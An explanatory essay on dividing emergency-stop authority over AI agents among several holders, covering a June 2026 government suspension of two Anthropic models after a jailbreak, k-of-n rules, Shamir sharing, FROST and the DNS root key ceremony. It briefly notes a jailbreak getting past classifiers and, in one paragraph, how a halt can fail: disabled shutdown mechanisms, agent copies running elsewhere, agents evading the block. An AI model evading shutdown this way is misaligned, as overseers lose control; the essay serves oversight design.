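# Threshold signatures and key ceremonies as a way to share emergency-stop authority over AI agents

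## What halt authority is, and the two ways it can fail

Halt authority is the recognised power to order a running system to stop. AI agents are programs built on AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Halt authority matters more as companies put these agents to work, because an agent that goes wrong keeps acting until somebody stops it. This power is considerable, and dividing it among several people is one way to make it safer. Cryptographers have tools for this. A threshold signature lets several people jointly sign a message that none of them could sign alone. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using an important key. Both tools are older than today's AI systems, and how well they suit stopping those systems is an open question.

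### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a single US government department stopped two AI models with a letter. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had released both on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners got it, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

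The trouble had started when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon told officials about it on the evening of Thursday, 11 June. Accounts of the Friday differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks, starting early in the day, in which the government tried to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable a test message about once a minute, logged his last answer at 9:57 p.m. and an error message at 9:59.

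The government's reason was national security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a serious way past Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or pull the model. In his account, the export controls were a reluctant last resort. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter described a wider worry that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

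Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the response disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found with other public models. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly every new release in the industry. A source close to the company also denied that it had ever refused to fix the problem. Anthropic did accept that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

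Outsiders have little evidence for judging the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted three days after the order that the letter was not public and that most of the record was second-hand, much of it from people with a stake in the outcome. Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could reproduce the one working exploit from Amazon's report. But it also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so the gap was worth closing.

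On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Four questions inside one order

The term "kill switch" combines four questions that the June case shows are separate: who may order a stop, on what evidence, who must obey, and who may lift it.

In June, the Commerce Department had to stretch existing export-control law to order a halt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the instrument as an "is-informed letter", signed by Lutnick, which lets the Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The Department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but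 says that this was the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. An executive order on AI from earlier that month does not say who may order a deployment halted, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July.

There was no agreed standard of evidence to meet. Lutnick cited the statutes that gave him the power to impose the restrictions. He did not explain why they were necessary, according to Bloomberg's reading of the letter, carried by Business Standard in *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others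 could find it. With such a scale, the two sides could have argued in June using a common measure of severity, but they would still have had to decide what score justifies a recall.

Anthropic had to obey under threat of civil and criminal penalties, but the consequences fell on its customers, who by the company's count number hundreds of millions. Most of them had no part in the dispute and no notice of it. A legal article on Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to take on new clients, run the compliance checks and send out the terms. The firm could manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for several weeks could be disastrous. Because a stop itself harms people, a needless one counts as a failure, not as an excess of caution.

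Lutnick had written that the licence requirement would last "until further notice", so the office that had imposed it kept the power to end it. In negotiations over lifting it, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. A group of senators later complained, in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), that Anthropic and the government had settled the terms over eighteen days out of public view.

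Cryptography can set whose agreement is needed for a stop and whose is needed for a restart. It can also let the party who must obey tell a genuine order from a forged one. People must still judge whether the evidence is good.

### Capture, paralysis and orders that do not work

Halt authority can fail through the people who hold it in two opposite ways. One is capture, which happens when people control halt authority without being entitled to it, or use it for a purpose it was not given for. For example, a pupil who sets off the school fire alarm to get out of an exam has captured it. The alarm works and the building empties, but the pupil has used it for something other than a fire.

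Paralysis is the failure to halt when a halt is needed, because too few of the people who hold halt authority are able or willing to use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station early one morning in February 2026 and caught his clothing in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button beside them, but none did before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

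People can read the June case as either failure, depending on whom they believe. On the government's account, Anthropic could have used its halt authority but would not, which is close to paralysis, until a department with the power to compel it stepped in. The harshest reading from the other side, which Rozenshtein reports without adopting, is that the order continued a campaign to punish a company already in a fight with the Pentagon. If so, it was capture, even though a lawful official signed the order. Anthropic itself called the affair a misunderstanding, and the public evidence does not establish a punitive motive. Still, the dispute shows that capture is harder to recognize when the rightful holder misuses the power than when a thief does, because the order looks the same from outside as a proper one.

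Both failures differ from a technical failure, in which a valid order is issued but the system keeps running. Someone may have disabled a device's shutdown mechanism, or a distant device may have lost the connection that carries the command. An agent may have copies running elsewhere, or may find a way around the block. Sharing the authority among more people fixes none of these problems, because they interfere with an order that people have already agreed to give. The June stop worked because Anthropic's users reached the models through servers that the company could shut them out of. But it was slow, taking more than four and a half hours from the letter to Willison's error message, and crude, cutting off everyone when the order covered only foreign nationals.

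### Keys, signatures and the k-of-n rule

Anthropic's staff had been on the phone with officials that Friday and had little reason to doubt where the letter came from. A data centre or an agent that has to obey an order within seconds can't phone the White House to confirm it. It needs a test it can run by itself, such as checking a digital signature.

A digital signature uses a pair of very large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives out the other, the public key. With a sound method, nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. To sign a message, the owner's computer combines it with the private key to produce a short string of characters, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. If even one comma in the message changes, the check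 fails.

A successful signature check proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that was or whether they had a good reason. A machine therefore cannot distinguish a stop order signed with a stolen key from a legitimate one. Signatures also don't expire, so an order from last year still passes the check today. To prevent this reuse, designers usually put a date or serial number inside the message and have the machine refuse old ones.

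The machine also has to know which public key to use to check a stop order's signature. That key must be installed beforehand, because a forger could send his own key with the order. A trust anchor is a public key that a receiver accepts in advance and uses to check other signatures. Whoever holds the matching private key can sign further keys, which the receiver will then accept too. The Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses, has a trust anchor at its root. If AI systems checked stop orders in the same way, control of the anchor's private key would amount to "root" halt authority, which needs no higher approval.

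That private key is too important to keep on an ordinary computer, so its owners would store it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key. Many HSMs erase the key if someone forces the casing open. An HSM makes it very hard to steal a copy of the key, but it does not stop an authorised operator from using it to sign the wrong message.

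Closing that gap requires a rule about how many people must act. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of n holders can act and fewer than k cannot. A holder is a person or body that has one of the n keys, cards or shares. A company that requires any two of its three directors to sign a large cheque uses a 2-of-3 rule. The June order was formally 1-of-1, because Lutnick's signature alone was enough to impose it and to lift it, however many colleagues he consulted.

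Suppose instead that five bodies share the power to order a stop, and any three of them can issue the order. An attacker would have to corrupt, deceive or rob three holders to issue a wrongful order. A rightful order can still go out if two holders are missing or refuse to sign, but not if three are. In general, if any k of n holders can order a stop, a wrongful order requires k compromised holders, and n-k+1 absent or unwilling holders can block a rightful one.

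Raising the threshold to four out of five makes a wrongful order harder, since it takes four bad holders. But two holders who are unreachable or undecided are now enough to prevent a rightful one. At five out of five, every holder has a veto, and an accident to any one of them also blocks the order. At one out of five, a needed stop is lost only if all five holders fail, but any single rogue can order a needless one. For a fixed number of holders, a higher threshold reduces the risk of capture and increases the risk of paralysis.

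Adding holders can make both failures less likely. With nine holders and a threshold of five, it takes five of them to abuse the power and five to block it. But somebody has to find, vet and keep in touch with all nine, and reach five of them in an emergency, even at an inconvenient time.

The two failures can also overlap in a less obvious way, when capture looks like hesitation from outside. Someone who wants a dangerous system to keep running can block a halt without forging anything, by bribing or threatening enough holders not to sign, or by persuading them that the decision can wait.

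So far this section has considered how many people hold halt authority, but not what those people are like. Anyone standing at the escalator could have stopped it, yet it ran on for twenty minutes. The June order raises the opposite concern, that a halt may have been unwarranted. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's account, in which the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director joined Lutnick in that day's calls, and officials were unmoved by what Anthropic's chief executive told them. Requiring signatures from any two of those three officials would probably not have stopped the order.

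## Three ways to make a key need several people

A rule that any three of five bodies can order a stop takes effect only once machines enforce it, and they can do so in three ways. A hardware security module (HSM) can stay locked until three people help open it. The machine that receives the order can count signatures and ignore any order with fewer than three. Or the five bodies can each hold a piece of one key, so that two of them cannot produce a valid signature. All three arrangements satisfy the k-of-n rule, but they fail differently when a device stops working correctly, and they leave different records of who gave the order.

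### Where the counting happens

The HSM arrangement keeps the whole key in one device. *Mission Impossible* (Salin and Fokin, 2021) sketches a version for company networks, as a guideline and not a tested system. Machines on separate parts of the network each hold a share of what unlocks the HSM containing the master key, and they must combine those shares by a joint computation to open it. The operators of the DNS root protect its key on the same principle, with people and smartcards in place of networked machines. In the simplest setup, an open HSM signs whatever the attached computer sends it, so the k-of-n rule applies to opening the HSM and not to each signature. An attacker who finds a flaw in the device also needs no help from any share holder, because the whole key is inside.

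In a multi-signature scheme, each of the five bodies has its own complete key pair, so there is no common key to guard. The receiver stores all five public keys and the number of signatures required, which is three. When an order arrives, the receiver checks each signature against the list and counts how many different holders have signed. A thief who steals one holder's key gets only one of the three signatures needed. The drawback is that the receiver needs a new list whenever a holder changes and has to count correctly. If its software failed to notice that the same holder had signed three times, one person could stop the system.

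A threshold signature scheme splits a single private key into shares. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes this as a joint computation that does the work of the usual algorithm without ever assembling the key in one place. The receiver stores one public key and checks the signature as it would any other, so it needs no new software and can't tell that several people were involved.

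| Arrangement | Where the full key exists | What the receiver checks | Can anyone identify the signers later? | What one bad device can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM that k people unlock | Inside the HSM and any backups | One ordinary signature | Only from records of the unlocking | A bad HSM can sign anything or refuse to sign; a bad card can only fail to help |
| Multi-signature | There is no common key; each holder has a full key of their own | At least k signatures, against a list of n public keys | Yes, from the signatures | Add one false signature or withhold a real one |
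| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders generated it jointly | One ordinary signature | Not from the signature | Spoil a signing attempt, but not forge a signature |

The choice depends a good deal on the receiver. A data centre can easily store five public keys and accept a new list from time to time. The HSM and the threshold signature have an advantage for a chip that leaves the factory with one public key fixed in its circuits, because holders can join or leave without any change to the chip.

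### Shamir's secret sharing

Threshold signatures build on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share a secret among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can work out the line from their points and find the secret, but one person can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

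Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by a prime number. This example uses 17, while real systems use primes of around 76 digits. Suppose the secret is 11 and the dealer picks the slope 5 at random, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 16. For holder 2, f(2) = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4, so holder 2 receives 4. For holder 3, f(3) = 26, so holder 3 receives 9.

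To recover the secret, holders 1 and 3 each multiply their share by a weight that depends only on who is present. The weight for holder i is j/(j − i), where j is the other holder's number. With more holders present, the weight is the product of one such fraction for each of the others. Holder 1 therefore has the weight 3/2. Since 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 on the clock, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, so 3/2 becomes 3 × 9 = 27, which is 10 on the clock. Holder 3 has the weight 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2, which becomes −9, or 8 on the clock. Adding the weighted shares gives 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232. Dividing 232 by 17 leaves a remainder of 11, which is the secret.

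Holder 1 can't learn anything about the secret from her share, 16, alone. She knows that the secret plus the slope makes 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16; if it were 3, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the dealer picked the slope at random, all 17 are as likely as they were before she got her share. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) calls the scheme "perfect" because a group that is too small can do no better than guess. Faster computers don't help, because no amount of computation can rule out any of the possible secrets.

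For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. Salin and Fokin report that Shamir proposed setting n to 2k − 1, which gives five shares when k = 3. The secret then survives the loss of any two shares, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it.

Recovering the secret works well for restoring a backup, but it is a poor way to use a signing key because the computer that combines the shares ends up with the whole key. If three bodies combine their shares to sign their first stop order, whoever controls that computer can sign every later order alone. A threshold signature lets the holders sign with their shares without ever combining them into the key.

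### The dealer problem and distributed key generation

The person who picked the 11 and the 5, called the dealer, knows the secret before any holder does. A dealer who keeps a copy can use the halt authority alone from the first day. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) write in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* that the holders have to trust the dealer to use good randomness, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares. The holders can't verify the deletion, and even years later, a stop order that the dealer signed alone would look the same as one from three honest bodies.

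A dealer can also leave the holders unable to sign by handing out shares that don't lie on the same line. The holders might discover this only in an emergency. A method that Paul Feldman published in 1987 lets them check their shares at the start. It relies on a one-way operation on an elliptic curve. Given a fixed public point B and any number a, a computer can quickly calculate a times B, written aB, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a from aB. The operation preserves addition, so aB + bB always equals (a + b)B. In the example, the dealer would publish 11B and 5B. Holder 2, whose share is 4, checks that 4B equals 11B + 2 × 5B. If it doesn't, the share is wrong and the holder refuses to go on. With only 17 possible values, anyone could find the 11 by trial, but with a 76-digit prime they could not. The holders also have to compare the published values, since a dealer could show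 different ones to different people.

Feldman's check catches a dealer who hands out bad shares, but not one who keeps a copy of the key. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by making every holder a dealer of one part of the key. Suppose holder 1 picks the line 3 + 2x, holder 2 picks 6 + 9x and holder 3 picks 2 + 11x, each in private. Each holder evaluates their line at 1, 2 and 3 and sends each other holder the value at that holder's number. Holder 1 ends up with 5, 15 and 13, which add up to 33, or 16 on the clock. The three lines add up to 11 + 22x, or 11 + 5x on the clock, so the holders have the same shares as in the earlier example. The key is again 11, but no one picked it and no single holder knows it.

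The holders still run Feldman's check on each other's values. A holder who sends his contribution last could choose it after seeing what the others published and so steer the resulting key. Most protocols therefore add a safeguard, such as making each holder commit to a contribution before seeing the others' or prove that he knows the number behind it. All this takes more messages and more software than using a dealer. The alternative is to keep the dealer and have witnesses watch it, as in a key ceremony.

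### FROST step by step

Connolly and colleagues set out FROST, a threshold version of the Schnorr signature, in the public specification RFC 9591. An ordinary Schnorr signer has a private key s and a public key P = sB. To sign a message, she picks a random number r, called a nonce, which she will use only once, and computes R = rB. A hash function turns R, P and the message into an unpredictable number c, called the challenge. She then computes z = r + c·s. The signature is R and z, and the receiver checks that zB = R + cP. Without s, a forger can't find a matching z, because any change to R or the message also changes c.

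In FROST, the numbers s and r are both split among the holders. A coordinator, which may be a server or one of the holders, passes messages between them but never learns a secret.

In the first round, each participating holder i picks two fresh nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and keeps them secret. The holder then sends the coordinator two commitments, Dᵢ = dᵢB and Eᵢ = eᵢB, which fix the nonces without revealing them.

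In the second round, the coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments. From these, each holder computes three things that come out the same for everybody:

- a binding factor ρᵢ for each participant, which is a hash of the public key, the message, the list of commitments and the participant's number;
- the joint value R, which is the sum of Dᵢ + ρᵢEᵢ over all participants;
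- the challenge c, a hash of R, the public key and the message, exactly as in an ordinary Schnorr signature.

Each holder then uses their share sᵢ, with Shamir's weight λᵢ, to compute a response:

zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c

The coordinator adds the responses to get z and publishes R and z as the signature.

The example from above shows why this works. Holders 1 and 3 have the shares 16 and 9 and the weights 10 and 8. Holder 1 picks the nonces 3 and 5, and holder 3 picks 7 and 2. Hashes would determine the binding factors and the challenge; in this example, the binding factors are 3 and 6, and the challenge is 4. Holder 1's response is 3 + 5 × 3 + 10 × 16 × 4 = 658, or 12 on the clock. Holder 3's is 7 + 2 × 6 + 8 × 9 × 4 = 307, or 1. The sum is 13. The nonce parts add up to 37, or 3 on the clock, so a single signer with the whole key 11 and the nonce 3 would have computed 3 + 4 × 11 = 47,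 which is also 13. The two holders have produced the same answer without the key appearing on either of their devices.

The receiver checks zB = R + cP as usual. Connolly and colleagues designed two variants of the scheme so that software for the common signature formats Ed25519 and Ed448 accepts their signatures. A machine that can already check Ed25519 signatures could therefore obey a threshold-signed stop order without modification.

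The second nonce and the binding factor prevent a forgery that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr. In those versions, a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once, wait for the honest holders' commitments, and then choose his own commitments so that their responses to several harmless messages combined into a valid signature on a message they had never seen. In FROST, changing the message or any commitment changes every binding factor, so responses from different sessions can no longer be combined this way.

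The nonces are the most delicate part of the protocol. If an ordinary Schnorr signer uses the same r for two messages, anyone can subtract one signature from the other and solve for the key, since z − z′ = (c − c′)·s. In FROST, three responses made with the same pair of nonces are normally enough to work out a holder's share. Ordinary Ed25519 software avoids bad randomness by deriving the nonce from the key and the message, but this is dangerous in a group because a dishonest holder could change his own commitment and have the others sign the same message again. They would then answer a new challenge with old nonces. FROST therefore requires fresh randomness each time, and each device has to delete its nonces after use. Restoring a device from a backup could bring back used nonces without its owner noticing.

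With these precautions, Connolly and colleagues claim that an attacker who controls the coordinator and k − 1 of the holders still can't forge a signature. The guarantee doesn't cover a holder who approves a harmful message by mistake, so they recommend that each holder check what it is signing.

### Holders who drop out or refuse

FROST protects much better against capture than against paralysis. Once the coordinator has picked the participants, all of them have to finish. If three of five bodies begin to sign a stop order and one loses its connection between the rounds, the attempt fails and the group has to start again with new nonces. A fourth body can't step in halfway, because the binding factors, the challenge and the weights all depend on who is taking part.

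The coordinator can identify a holder who sends a wrong response, because each holder has a public value Pᵢ = sᵢB and a correct response satisfies zᵢB = Dᵢ + ρᵢEᵢ + c·λᵢPᵢ. A holder who sends nothing is harder to judge, since they may be hostile, asleep or cut off, and FROST itself has no way to deal with them.

Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a protocol that wraps around FROST and solves much of this problem. The coordinator keeps a list of holders it is not waiting on. As soon as k names are on the list, it starts a signing session with those holders and takes them off. A holder who responds correctly also sends commitments for a future session and goes back on the list, while one who stays silent or sends an invalid response does not. Each bad holder can therefore make only one session fail. If three of five holders have to sign and two are bad, at least one of the first three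 sessions will succeed. The coordinator never has to decide how long to wait before giving up on a holder, which helps when an attacker may be slowing the network down.

The coordinator is still a weak point, because it can refuse to do its job. The holders can do without one if each sends every message to all the others, or they can keep several coordinators ready. Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes accepts designs in which an attacker can abort a signing, if availability isn't critical to the application. Availability is critical for a stop order, so FROST would be a poor choice without ROAST or something like it.

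No protocol helps if too many holders don't want to sign. Desmedt and Slinko model this as a game in which everybody in the group benefits once enough holders act, but only those who act bear a burden, such as lost time or responsibility for the result. On these assumptions, a holder who expects enough others to sign does better by leaving it to them. If she expects nobody else to sign, signing alone burdens her and achieves nothing. So all five bodies could stay silent even though each wants the system stopped. Desmedt and Slinko also point out that a refusal can be for the best. The holders of a signing key act as experts who approve or reject a proposal, and a holder who thinks a stop would do more harm than good is supposed to withhold her signature.

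### Who signed, and what happens when holders change

A threshold signature doesn't show who made it. Desmedt and Slinko think this privacy can be essential, and give the example of officials who jointly launch a nuclear missile and have to live with the deaths. Holders of halt authority might want it too, since a company that loses millions to a stop could retaliate against them. But the privacy also protects holders who abuse their power, and if an attacker forges an order, it hides which devices the attacker used.

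One remedy is for each holder to sign a log entry with a personal key before taking part. This helps against carelessness but offers little protection against conspiracy, because three colluding holders can skip the log and their stop order will still pass the check. Another remedy is an accountable threshold scheme, in which the signature contains the signers' encrypted identities and only someone with a tracing key can read them. The receiver generally needs a different check for these signatures, so they lose the advantage of looking like ordinary ones. With a multi-signature, three holders can't issue an order without identifying themselves.

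Multi-signatures are less convenient when a holder leaves, since every receiver needs a new list. With a threshold signature, the holders can refresh the shares and keep the public key. Each holder creates a random line that passes through zero and hands out points on it, as in distributed key generation, and everyone adds the points they receive to their old share. Suppose these lines add up to 4x. The shared line changes from 11 + 5x to 11 + 9x, and the shares change from 16, 4 and 9 to 3, 12 and 4, but the secret is still 11. If a thief combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one, he gets 10 × 16 + 8 × 4 = 192, which is 5 on the clock instead of 11.

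To bring in new holders, k of the current holders each split their share among the new group. Each new member then combines the pieces he receives into a share of the same key. The group can change k and n at the same time. Removing a departing holder from the coordinator's list is not enough, because his share can still be combined with k − 1 others to use the key.

Refreshing protects against an attacker who breaks into one holder's system this year and another's next year, but only if the holders delete their old shares. If three former members of a 3-of-5 group kept their shares from the same period, they can still compute the key, and the only fix is to replace the key at every receiver. Brandão and Peralta ask teams to discuss how their schemes would recover from leaked shares, but they don't require a working mechanism.

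### Flaws in threshold ECDSA

FROST is relatively simple because the Schnorr formula only adds secrets together, and the holders can do their parts of the addition separately. The formula for ECDSA, another very widely used type of signature, divides by the secret nonce. To sign jointly, the holders therefore have to multiply secrets that are split among them, which takes a much more complicated protocol. In many designs, they exchange encrypted numbers and attach proofs that the numbers are well formed.

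Security researchers have published several attacks on threshold ECDSA software, including libraries that companies used to protect cryptocurrency. A typical fault was a missing or incomplete check of one of these proofs. A single malicious participant could then send malformed numbers, learn a little from each reply and work out the other holders' shares, sometimes after only a few signatures. An attacker should have needed k holders, but because of the faulty code he needed only one. Multi-signature software can have bugs too, but the holders never compute anything together, so one holder's device cannot get another's key this way.

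### Standards and quantum computers in late 2026

Threshold signatures don't yet have an official US standard. RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group and states that it is not a standard. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is running a public call for threshold schemes and published the final version of the call in January 2026. Teams first present a short plan, then submit a full package with a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST gathered 26 plans in the first round, 10 in the second and 24 in the third, including one from a twelve-member FROST team.

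The process is behind its original timetable. Brandão and Peralta had set 22 June 2026 as the deadline for the last round of plans and 19 October for the complete packages. NIST later moved the first deadline to 7 August, and the talks for that round ran until 13 October, with the package deadlines still unconfirmed. A report on the submissions was due around 2027, but it would only describe the proposals and perhaps recommend further work. NIST has also been slow to finish its own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures, which it still listed in 2026 as a draft from August 2022.

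Quantum computers make the delay more serious. A large enough one could compute s from sB and so break Schnorr signatures, ECDSA and FROST. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow, by 2035, the vulnerable signatures it has standardised, unless they are combined with a quantum-resistant one. A company can replace the stop key of a cloud service well before then, but a key fixed in a chip that stays in use for ten years is already a concern.

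FROST's methods don't carry over easily to quantum-resistant signatures. ML-DSA, one such signature that NIST has standardised, also combines a nonce with the key, but the signer has to discard any attempt whose result would reveal information about the key, then try again. A group has to decide jointly whether to discard each attempt, without revealing the failed ones to one another. Signatures built from hash functions are also hard to adapt, because they lack the additive structure that lets holders work separately and sum the results.

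Researchers are working on both problems. NIST's list of proposals includes Mithril, Quorus and TALUS for threshold ML-DSA, ATMACA for Falcon, Kettle for HAWK, and Haystack for hash-based signatures. The Mithril and TALUS teams have indicated that patents may apply. So far the proposals are plans of about six pages each, and NIST has not evaluated them.

A group that wants a quantum-resistant stop key today can use a multi-signature, in which each holder signs separately with ordinary ML-DSA and the receiver counts the signatures. Three signatures at the smallest ML-DSA setting take up about seven kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for one Ed25519 signature, but the difference is negligible for a data centre.

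## How the DNS root key is held and used

Since 2010, the operators of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, have protected its root with a signing key kept whole inside an HSM that no single person can unlock. They have held more than sixty key ceremonies in front of witnesses and cameras. The key is an imperfect model for halt authority because it does not stop anything and its holders work to a timetable instead of answering emergencies. But it offers sixteen years of public evidence on how people share control of an important key and what problems they run into.

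### Names, resolvers and the chain of signatures

Computers find each other by numerical addresses, and the DNS translates names such as www.example.org into those addresses. When someone types a name into a browser, their computer sends it to a resolver, a server that their internet provider or a public service usually runs. The resolver works through the name from right to left. It queries a root server to find the servers for .org, queries one of those to find the servers for example.org, and gets the address from one of those. Twelve organisations run the root servers. The servers all provide the same file, the root zone, which lists the servers for every top-level domain, such as .org, .com or .uk.

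The original DNS gave resolvers no way to check the answers they received, so an attacker who slipped a resolver a false answer could send its users to the wrong machine. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures, including one at each level on a fingerprint of the key for the level below. To check the address of www.example.org, a resolver verifies that the address is signed with example.org's key, that the fingerprint of example.org's key is signed with .org's key, and that the fingerprint of .org's key is signed with the root's key. There is no level above the root to sign its key, so the resolver must already have the root's public key, which is called its trust anchor.

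Signatures can pass trust down this chain only if there is already a reason to trust the anchor at the top. That reason "is outside the DNSSEC protocol", according to *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. The ceremonies are an attempt to give people a reason to trust the root key.

The root has two keys, each run by a different organisation. Verisign, a US company, maintains the root zone file and signs its contents with the zone signing key (ZSK). The file changes often, so Verisign needs this key on a working system every day. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, has the key signing key (KSK), which signs only the root's own set of keys, including Verisign's. The public half of the KSK is the trust anchor. ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the KSK as part of a group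 of registry services known as IANA.

Because the KSK signs so rarely, ICANN can keep it offline and behind locks. Verisign replaces its own key every three months, which is easy because the KSK signs each new one. Replacing the KSK is hard because every resolver that checks signatures has to be updated with the new trust anchor.

The two keys also divide power between ICANN and Verisign. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps guard one key from helping to guard the other. Verisign could sign a false root zone with its current key, but it needs ICANN to approve its next key. ICANN can withhold that approval but does not sign or distribute the zone.

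### The people behind each lock

ICANN keeps the KSK and holds ceremonies at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has enough equipment to work without the other. The doors form a series of tiers, with stricter rules further in. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), a system administrator can pass the first three tiers alone, but needs an internal witness to enter the ceremony room, and both a witness and the ceremony administrator to enter the safe room beyond it.

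The ceremony administrator, the internal witness and the safe security controllers are all employees. The administrator leads the proceedings, the witness attests that everyone followed the procedure, and the controllers open the two safes. One safe contains the HSMs and a laptop, and the other contains a set of small deposit boxes.

The outsiders are trusted community representatives, people from the internet community with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each site has seven crypto officers, who each keep a metal key to a deposit box. The box holds the smartcard or other credential that helps to unlock the HSM. A separate group of seven, the recovery key share holders, have shares that can be used to rebuild the key that encrypts the KSK backups. They keep these shares in sealed bags in different parts of the world.

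| To do this | These people must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Open the two safes | One of two controllers for each safe |
| Unlock an HSM | Three of the site's seven crypto officers |
| Get at the encrypted backups | One ceremony administrator, one internal witness and one controller |
| Rebuild the key that encrypts the backups | Five of seven recovery key share holders |

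Using the KSK therefore takes at least seven people: four staff and three outsiders. They must all attend in person, since a crypto officer's metal key can only be used at the box.

ICANN recently replaced its old Keyper HSMs with Luna modules made by Thales. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which covers both makes, still requires three of seven crypto officers to activate a module and five of seven shares to recover the backup key. However, backups now go onto small backup HSMs instead of smartcards. For the Luna's version of the backup key, PTI also lists five of seven crypto officers as an alternative to five share holders. The policy accepts newer modules certified to level 3 of the current US federal standard, whereas it required level 4 of the previous standard, so on paper the new hardware can have somewhat weaker physical protection.

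PTI says it chose these combinations so that, if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270, and the chance that each safe has at least one dishonest controller is about 1 in 105. The chance of both is about 1 in 28,000, and the overall chance is lower still because collusion would also require a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness.

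This calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. But the four staff members work for the same organisation, and a single instruction or court order could reach them all. If it did, the crypto officers would be the only barrier left, and the chance of successful collusion would return to about 1 in 270.

### One ceremony from start to finish

Verisign writes a key signing request a month or two before the ceremony. This file contains the public keys that Verisign wants the KSK to sign for the next calendar quarter. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by the Verisign engineer Duane Wessels, shows the request for the last quarter of 2022, which divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own bundle of keys. Verisign sends the file to IANA, which stores it securely until the ceremony.

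On the day, the ceremony administrator and the internal witness let the group into the safe room, and the controllers open the safes. Staff take out an HSM and the laptop. The crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes and remove their credentials, which are in individually numbered, tamper-evident bags. Back in the ceremony room, the administrator starts the laptop from a read-only disc. Neither the laptop nor the HSM is connected to any outside network.

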